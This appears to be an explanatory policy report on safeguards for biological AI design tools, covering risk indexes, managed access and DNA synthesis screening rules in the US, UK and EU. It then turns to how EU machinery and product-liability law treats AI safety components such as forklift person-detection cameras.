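In 2025 the research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index for these tools. They found 1,131 tools, 890 of them by searching the literature and the rest through experts and targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 with potentially advanced capabilities, then chose 57 that covered a variety of tasks and designs. They scored each one on its potential for misuse and on how mature and available it was.

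Thirteen tools (23 per cent) were rated "red", meaning that reducing their risk was a high priority. Fifteen were "amber", meaning that they needed case-by-case review, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60 per cent of the red tools were open source.

The 23 per cent applies only to a selection of advanced tools, not to biological models in general. Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools to test in more depth, and a red rating does not show that anyone could use the tool to cause harm. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a continuously updated successor that RAND is now building, which will include a calculator for developers to assess their own models.

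Epoch AI counted safeguards rather than risks. It searched for papers on biological models released since September 2024, then used language models to narrow about 34,000 candidates to 1,196 models and to extract the details of each. People reviewed the 72 most notable models and every claim of a safeguard.

Only 3.2 per cent of the models had a documented safeguard. The count included the leading language models, 95 per cent of which had one, compared with 1.4 per cent (about 17) of the other models. Only 2.3 per cent of all the models had been evaluated for dangerous abilities. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, reported an earlier count of about 360 models and also found safeguards in fewer than 3 per cent. That count favoured leading models, so the two figures don't show a trend.

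The problem is smaller than these numbers suggest, because many of the models probably need no safeguard. The count could also have missed safeguards that a paper did not mention. The share of red-rated tools with an effective safeguard would be more useful, but neither survey reports it.

### Comparing the safeguards

Developers can leave hazardous data out of training. The training data for Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 excludes certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. This takes little effort and needs no supervision after release. However, Epoch AI warns that anyone with the model's parameters can restore the missing ability by training it further on the excluded data. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to people who develop vaccines against those pathogens.

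Managed access keeps the model on the developer's servers or limits who can obtain it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes that developers assess a tool's risk, offer different levels of access, and verify that users are legitimate. A developer can withdraw access after a problem, which is impossible once people have copies. But most developers are university groups, and few have staff to check applicants. Only 3.8 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's count were available solely through a controlled interface.

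Evaluation before release could show which models need restrictions, so that the others can stay open. This is harder than testing a chatbot, whose answers an expert can read and judge. Finding out whether a designed protein works requires laboratory tests, and making a dangerous one would create the hazard the test is meant to prevent. Evaluators therefore have to rely on computer predictions and harmless substitutes, both of which can give wrong results. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that voluntary testing is less likely to succeed because the developers are numerous and spread over many countries.

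Screening takes place later, when someone orders synthetic DNA. The supplier compares the order with a list of sequences of concern and checks who the customer is. Researchers have found that screening software can miss hazardous sequences, including some designed with AI, and the software's developers have been updating it.

False alarms are a problem here because real threats are rare, like faulty parts on a good production line. If one order in 100,000 had a hostile purpose and the software flagged 1 per cent of the legitimate ones, staff would have to clear about 1,000 legitimate orders for each hostile one. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, therefore includes low cost and little friction for legitimate customers among its goals for 2030. Other goals are that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen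 both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests.

Attacks are so rare that nobody can measure how many each safeguard prevents. The case for screening is the strongest, because it works the same way whether a design came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Managed access makes sense for the few new models that an evaluation finds dangerous. Leaving data out of training is worthwhile for open models, but it mainly stops people who lack the skill or the data to retrain them.

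### The case against restrictions

Opponents of tighter rules point out that a person would still need a laboratory, equipment and practical skill to turn a design into something harmful. The Belfer Center, which supports stronger safeguards, agrees that these barriers still matter but thinks they are weakening. *AI and Biorisk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that people can already cause biological harm without AI, and that a narrow focus on AI may draw attention away from more basic gaps in biosecurity. This is a good argument against relying only on rules for models, and it strengthens the case for screening DNA orders.

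Openness also has clear benefits. About 58 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's count come with public code to run them, and 46 per cent share their training data. Sharing code and data lets one group build on another's work, and lets outsiders discover leaked test data or a weak baseline. If a university had to vet every user of a harmless protein model, it might stop releasing such models, and researchers at small or poorly funded institutions would probably lose the most.

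Hopkins replies that the AI Act would place its strictest duties only on the most powerful models and that it exempts purely scientific work. This partly answers the objection, but companies develop many of the best-known models for commercial use, and academics also rely on them.

### Policy in the United States, the UK and the EU

American policy mostly concentrates on physical materials and places few restrictions on the models. In July 2026 the White House ended federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to physically produce a dangerous design. A group of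 federal agencies will monitor developments in AI and biology.

Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, recount. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy to replace its 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties, which take full effect in October 2027:

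- Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- Suppliers also have to check who their customers are, report orders that the software flags, and store their records for eight years or more.
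- A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

NIST will itself test the screening software and the suppliers, and its tests will be much better evidence than a supplier's own assurance. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and NIST's work depends on its budget. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, together with leaders of American DNA suppliers, called for mandatory screening in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

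The UK government's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a project from a weekend research event, found four UK policy instruments relevant to protein-design models, compared with 14 in the United States. It describes the rules in both countries as fragmented and aimed mostly at what happens after a model has produced a design. The dashboard is a quick survey rather than a legal study, but its description matches the American policies.

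The European Commission has included DNA screening in its proposed Biotech Act, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Qureshi and colleagues describe the EU's biosecurity initiatives as at an early stage. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad sooner than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States.

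## AI in machinery: EU safety law and liability

The EU's AI Act does not seem to cover the protein model ESM3. It was going to cover AI in industrial machines directly, but in July 2026 the EU decided to regulate that AI through machinery law instead. The new AI requirements for machines don't exist yet. A new product liability law changes who pays when a machine injures someone, and it applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

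### How a machine part becomes high-risk

An AI system can enter the Act's high-risk category in two ways. One is through a list of uses, which includes recruitment and the safety of water, gas and electricity supplies. The other is for products, and it has two conditions:

1. The AI system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
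2. That law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside organisation, called a notified body, checks the product before it goes on sale.

Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly, alongside the product's own law. These requirements include risk management, suitable training and test data, automatic logs, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, cars and trains, hardly any of the Act applies directly, but the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under each sector's own law.

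### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's main safety law for machines, through delegated acts. These are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

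The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start for products in Section A, and the AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

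Even after the start date, a manufacturer can keep selling new units of an AI system without meeting the Act's rules if it sold the first unit before that date and the design has not changed significantly. The delegated acts will presumably have to specify whether a similar exception applies to machines.

The list of duties that the Commission must carry over from the Act omits some, including those in Article 26. That article requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to have competent people oversee it. It no longer applies to AI in machinery, and the Machinery Regulation is poorly suited to such duties because it mostly addresses companies that make and sell machines. General EU law on health and safety at work still binds employers.

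A revised Article 25 is also missing. It generally requires an AI system's original supplier to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" when another company turns the system into a high-risk one.

### Three systems under the new definition

An AI system is a safety component if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it fulfils a safety function, which now means that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider states that purpose, for example in the instructions and sales material. Recital 7, in the regulation's preamble, excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety.

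The second part of the definition covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. A new Article 6(1b) confirms that even an optimiser is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the new definition, but explain a safety function in almost the same words. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The draft's examples suggest how the definition would apply to three common industrial systems:

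| System | Intended to prevent harm? | Could its failure endanger people? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift camera that detects people and applies the brakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bearing-wear predictor | Depends on the bearing and the stated purpose | Depends on the machine and how the factory maintains it | Sometimes |
| Throughput optimiser that sets the speed of a packing line | No | Only if nothing else keeps the speed safe | Usually not |

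The forklift camera is the clearest case. The European Commission gives a similar example, a vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and slows or stops the robot to prevent injury.

For the wear predictor, the answer depends on what the bearing does. A seized bearing in a conveyor motor stops the line and loses the factory money, but a failed bearing in a hoist could drop the load on someone. The draft guidelines count detecting worn parts as a safety function if their failure could cause harm. The second limb could still apply even if the supplier describes the predictor purely as a way to save money on maintenance.

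That part of the definition is hard to apply here because the predictor doesn't cause the bearing to wear. The draft defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, which can include leaving a product in an unsafe state. If the factory stopped inspecting the hoist by hand and relied on the predictor instead, a missed warning would leave a dangerous bearing in service. If inspections continued, it would be harder to argue that the predictor's failure had increased the danger. The same software could therefore be a safety component in one factory but not in another, and its supplier may not know how each customer will use it.

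The throughput optimiser has no safety function, so it is a safety component only if its failure would be dangerous. In the draft guidelines' home heating examples, a system that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but a system that only schedules the heating is not, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill. Similarly, the optimiser would be a safety component if the packing line could run fast enough to throw heavy parts at workers, unless a separate device limited the speed. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to build in the independent protection that safety engineers already recommend.

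The law is less clear about an optimiser that could wreck the machine but not hurt anyone. The definition covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the optimiser is excluded, and an authority could reply that the definition still applies. The draft guidelines count damaged property as harm but not purely financial loss, so they don't settle the question.

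### Which machines need an outside check

A safety component is high-risk only if the second condition is also met. The Machinery Regulation lists machines and parts that need a stricter assessment. A notified body must always assess products in Part A. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European technical standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The draft guidelines treat products in both parts as meeting the second condition.

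Part A is short because negotiators cut the number of categories that need a third-party assessment from 25 to six before the regulation was adopted in 2023, according to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions.

Two of the six categories concern machine learning, and IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes both. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The other covers machines with such systems built in, but applies only to those systems. An ordinary forklift is not on the list, so a camera built into one would need assessment by a notified body only if it counted as "self-evolving". A camera sold separately could also fall under Part B, which includes protective devices that detect people.

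Nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. A network that keeps retraining itself during operation clearly qualifies. A frozen network learned its behaviour from data but no longer changes, so a manufacturer could argue that it does not evolve. But excluding frozen networks would leave the two categories almost empty, because the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows a system to learn during operation only if it is fully separate from the safety functions. Including them therefore seems more sensible, even though it stretches the wording.

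Industry associations for construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and lifting equipment asked the Commission to postpone the assessment rules for these two categories until at least 24 months after an official guide had explained the terms. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed the request. By March 2026 the associations had dropped it without giving a reason and were asking only to delay the cybersecurity rules.

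The second condition also limits the effect of the definition's second part. An optimiser might count as a safety component because it could endanger people, but neither machine-learning category covers it because it does not ensure a safety function. Unless the packing line itself is on the list, the optimiser is not high-risk. The manufacturer must still make the whole machine safe under the general requirements of machinery law, but the AI-specific requirements will not apply.

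### The case against duplication

The legislators moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlaps between the two laws. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer whose machine contains an AI collision detector should need one conformity assessment, instead of one for the detector under the AI Act and another for the machine. EUROGIP also notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them.

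The evidence for duplication is weak, however. The preamble to the same regulation states that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, and lists three provisions that let companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. Two months earlier, the European Commission wrote in draft guidelines that these provisions allow compliance "within a single compliance framework". industriAll Europe asked whether there was any evidence that the old arrangement disproportionately burdened machinery manufacturers.

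A single law would still be more convenient for a small company that makes packing machines, which would otherwise have to follow two sets of definitions, standards and guidance. But the value of that convenience depends on whether the new requirements are as strict as the old ones.

### The case that protection lapses

Ståhl and Romani (2026), both leaders of ETUC, present the trade unions' case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but afterwards no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act would have required safeguards against this, that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent, and that workers may now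 have to wait until August 2028 for such safeguards.

The complaint about the wait is only partly fair, because the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules caused the delay. Those rules also start on 2 August 2028 for lifts and other Section A products, so machinery would have had to wait until then even if it had stayed in Section A.

The Machinery Regulation also has its own rules for self-evolving control systems, which apply from January 2027. Such a system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, to be kept for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. These rules would help investigators after the accident that Ståhl and Romani describe, if the braking system counted as self-evolving. But they don't require training data to include people stepping out from behind boxes.

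The unions' argument about delay by the Commission is stronger. The AI Act's requirements will automatically apply to an AI safety component in a lift from 2 August 2028. No such requirements will apply to one in a forklift until the delegated acts do, and Parliament or the Council can block an act by objecting within two months. Ståhl and Romani therefore want a clear timetable with milestones. They also point out that nobody yet knows how completely the requirements will carry over.

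Accident statistics can't show how much this matters. The Commission has hired a contractor to analyse accidents involving high-risk machinery, but the national data are inconsistent and lack detail, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Participants stressed that the study needs to establish the root cause of each accident, in particular whether the machine was at fault. Finding out whether a learned component was at fault would require more detail, such as the network version and what its camera recorded.

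### The state of the standards

Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and the rest are still in development.

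A quality management standard describes how a company should organise its work. It would not set a limit on how many people a forklift camera may miss, or specify the lighting conditions and types of clothing its tests should cover.

The machinery standards are further behind because they depend on the standards for the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) reported that its request for machinery standards, adopted in January 2025, covers AI-powered safety features and builds on the AI Act standards. Delays to the AI Act standards will probably delay the machinery standards too.

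In the meantime, experts are checking about 670 existing machinery standards against the new regulation. The Commission will attach restrictions to those that don't cover new requirements, such as AI safety. The restrictions matter most for products in Part B, whose makers can avoid using a notified body only if the standards they apply cover all the relevant requirements. Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but a product may need a supplementary one for its AI.

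The expert group, which has a subgroup on AI, is also preparing the official guide to the Machinery Regulation. The guide was still unfinished in April 2026, and the European Commission confirmed that it will not be binding. A manufacturer designing a camera for sale in 2028 therefore has to guess much of what an assessor will want to see. It is probably safest to collect evidence that any reasonable standard would require, such as miss rates for people who are standing, crouching or partly hidden, each measured on enough independent trials.

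### Who pays after an accident

Safety law applies before a machine goes on sale. After an accident, the injured person can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, which makes a manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 version, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

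The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a defective AI system makes a forklift unsafe and someone is injured, that person can claim full compensation from either the forklift's manufacturer or the company that supplied the AI system.

Suppose that a factory buys a driverless forklift in 2027. Its camera misses a worker who is crouching to pick up a box. The forklift hits the worker and then crashes into a packing line. With invented amounts, the losses might be:

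| Loss | Amount | Can someone claim it under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's care and lost earnings | €150,000 | Yes |
| Worker's pain and suffering | €40,000 | Yes, if national law compensates it |
| Worker's glasses and phone | €900 | Yes |
| The forklift | €60,000 | No, because it is the defective product |
| Packing line | €400,000 | No, because the factory uses it only for work |
| Lost production | €700,000 | No |

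The directive covers at most €190,900 of the €1,350,900 total, or about 14 per cent. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The phone is covered even if the worker sometimes uses it for work, because it is not used exclusively for that purpose.

In many EU countries, workplace accident insurance pays the injured worker first. If the insurer takes over the worker's claim, it can pursue the manufacturer under the directive.

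### Proving that a detector was defective

The worker must prove that the forklift was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider factors such as its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale and the safety rules that apply to it. If a product is meant to prevent harm, they also consider whether it failed to do so.

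A single miss does not by itself make the camera defective, because no detector finds everyone. The manufacturer might argue that its instructions excluded dim light or people close to the ground. That argument would probably fail if these conditions are common in warehouses, because courts consider a product's foreseeable use as well as its instructions.

The worker will usually know little about the camera, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the worker has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. This could include test results for crouching people, a description of the training data and a history of software updates. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

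If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The presumption based on a broken safety rule will be less useful for AI in machines until the delegated acts apply. A manufacturer that never tested its camera on crouching people might break a future rule on test data, but today the worker would have to rely on the general requirements for safe machines.

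A further presumption applies in complex cases. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, especially for technical or scientific reasons, the worker only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty.

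An expert could show that a defect is likely without knowing how the network works. Suppose the manufacturer states that the camera misses 1 person in 1,000. The expert places a crouching dummy in the forklift's path 40 times, and the camera misses it 6 times. At the stated rate, the chance of at least one miss in 40 runs is only about 4 per cent, so six misses practically rule out that rate for crouching people.

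The stated rate could still be true as an average over everyone the camera records, most of whom are standing. The dispute would then be about whether people are entitled to expect a forklift to detect someone crouching. They probably are, because workers often bend down to pick things up.

Logs may be harder to get. The factory will often hold the forklift's recordings, but the disclosure order applies only to the parties in the case, and the worker may not be suing the factory. An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim, but the Machinery Regulation requires the records of a self-evolving system to be kept for only one year, so the data could be gone if the worker waits until a long medical treatment ends.

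### Updates, retraining and older machines

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. They can't use this defence if the defect came from a software update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a new version of the network detected standing people better but crouching people worse, the forklift's manufacturer would be liable for any resulting harm.

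The factory could also become liable, because a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer. If the factory retrained the camera on its own images without the supplier's involvement, and this changed the risk enough to count as a substantial modification, the injured worker could claim against the factory. The same could apply to an engineering firm that adapted the system for the factory.

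A manufacturer can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may restrict this defence. The argument would be weak for the camera, because an afternoon of testing with a dummy would have revealed the problem.

The 1985 directive will still govern many accidents for years. For example, it applies to a forklift sold in 2025, whenever the accident happens. It does not mention software and contains none of the new rules on disclosure and presumptions.

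### What the factory can recover

The factory in the example loses €1,160,000 and cannot claim any of it under the directive. It can try to recover the money from its insurer, or from the supplier under their contract or national negligence law. Contracts for industrial equipment often cap the supplier's liability or exclude lost production. In a negligence claim, the factory usually has to prove that the supplier was careless and that this caused the crash, which is difficult when the cause lies inside a neural network.

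Liability for damage to business property can differ between EU countries. Under the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice allowed France to apply the same strict liability to such damage, and national laws can probably still do so under the new directive.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with negligence claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they would also have presumed a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI system did or failed to do. Businesses as well as individuals could have used the directive. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

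A factory therefore has to protect itself before it buys. It could ask for the camera's miss rates in conditions like the factory's, access to the logs and software history after an accident, and a liability cap that takes into account the cost of a wrecked production line. A large car manufacturer can probably insist on such terms, but a small warehouse will more often have to accept the supplier's standard contract.
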